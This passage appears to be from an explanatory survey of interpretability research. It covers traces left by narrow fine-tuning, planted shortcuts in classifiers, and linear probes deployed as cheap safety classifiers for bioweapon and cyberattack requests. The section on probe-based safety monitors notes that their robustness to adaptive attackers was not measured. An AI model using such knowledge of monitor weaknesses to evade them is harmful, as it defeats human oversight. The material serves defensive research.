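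Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved on unrelated text in two of them. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data greatly weakened the traces, even at one unrelated text for every ten on the subject, though it sometimes also weakened what the model learned. Fine-tuning for general chat left little or no trace.

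They therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones. A method may succeed on a test model only because narrow training made the change unusually easy to find. Planted shortcuts such as Falcon may also be easier to find than shortcuts that arise in ordinary data.

The 33 models were all generative, so small classifiers may not show the same traces. A constant shift towards cakes can help a generative model predict text about cakes, but a constant shift that favours neither label doesn't help a classifier. An analyst could look for traces by averaging the difference in activations between the complaint classifier and pretrained BERT on Wikipedia sentences, then checking whether the average points towards "complaint".

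### Cheap safety classifiers inside large models

Companies already use probes on large generative models as safety classifiers. A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the main model already computes. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compared probes with separate classifiers for detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and measured detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

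| Classifier | Extra computation, as % of the main model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | about 0.1 | Worse than the smallest separate model (0.6% cost) |
| Linear probe, moving average | about 0.1 | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3 | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Main model's last layer, retrained | about 4.25 | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

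The costs are illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model. The moving-average probe scores every token, keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value of that average as its final score. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.01, but the running average peaks at 0.999.

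Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. This broadly agrees with Merchant and colleagues' finding that only BERT's last layers needed to change for MNLI. However, when partly retrained and fully trained models did equally well on the harder test, the partly retrained ones had a much higher loss on data like the training set, so choosing between them by validation loss would have been misleading.

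A cheap classifier can also decide which prompts an expensive one needs to check. If $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the cost per harmless prompt is

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2.$$

If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, the second stage is as large as the main model, and a fraction $f=0.05$ of inputs reach the second stage, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute. In Anthropic's test, two-stage systems reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The attacks in the test set did not target these classifiers, so the test did not measure how well they would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

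Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later used a linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as the first stage of a system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic and needed about one-fortieth of the computation of their earlier single classifier. Google has also deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed how the probes combined tokens. Results also varied considerably between seeds, especially for non-linear probes, so the team trained many probes and selected the best on validation data.

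### What small classifiers can teach about large models

Small classifiers are good for trying out methods because an analyst can retrain one 30 times, plant a cue with a known effect and patch every head exactly, none of which is practical for the largest models. Probing, at least, is also useful at a much larger scale, since linear probes have worked on Claude and more complex probes on Gemini. Probes still had to be tested in new ways at that scale, as their failures on long prompts show. Error rates measured on small models may not hold for larger ones. Attribution patching, for instance, had a much larger average error for Gemma-2-2B on facts than for GPT-2 on names, though the tasks differed as well as the models.

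There is less reason to expect the mechanisms themselves to transfer. A BERT classifier gathers information in one vector and computes a few scores from it, while a generative model predicts the next word at every position and can output an intermediate result, then use it as input later. MiniLM's route from query words to [CLS] has no obvious counterpart in a model that generates an answer. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers became less stable as models got deeper. Even the way change is distributed across layers can differ between small and larger versions of the same design.

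Some general patterns seem to carry over. The timing of previous-token heads was similar across Trott's four model sizes, though these heads perform a very simple function and the largest model had only 410 million parameters. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. They ranked heads and MLP blocks by how well each one's direct contribution to the output answered questions about medical terms. The two models' rankings agreed substantially, with a weighted rank correlation of 0.72 for choosing definitions and 0.59 for recognising jargon. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how strongly existing parts contributed, which resembles what probing studies found in BERT. However, the scores leave out indirect effects through later layers, and the medical model was slightly worse at both tasks.

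Model size and output type need separate tests, since a large model such as Llama Guard 2 can also be a classifier. An analyst could plant the Falcon shortcut in BERT, in an 8-billion-parameter decoder with a classification head, and in the same decoder trained to write "complaint" or "other". The claim to test should describe what parts of the model do, for example that a few heads carry the name's effect to the position where the model produces its answer. If the claim holds for the first two models but not for the decoder that writes its answer, output type matters more than size.
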